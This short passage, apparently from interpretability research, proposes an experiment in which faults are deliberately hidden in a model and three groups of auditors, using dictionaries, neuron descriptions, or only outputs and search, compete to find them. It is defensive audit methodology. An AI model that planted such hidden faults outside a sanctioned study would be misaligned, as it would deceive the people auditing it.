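The decision about using dictionaries to find unknown concepts is the least secure, because the best evidence for it comes from text embeddings and from case studies chosen after they succeeded. To test it directly, researchers could hide several faults in a model and divide auditors into three groups. The first would get a dictionary, the second would get neuron descriptions, and the third would get only the model's outputs and a search tool. No group would get any hint of what the faults were. If the group with the dictionary found no more faults than the others in the same time, the main remaining reason to train new dictionaries for audits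 would be gone.
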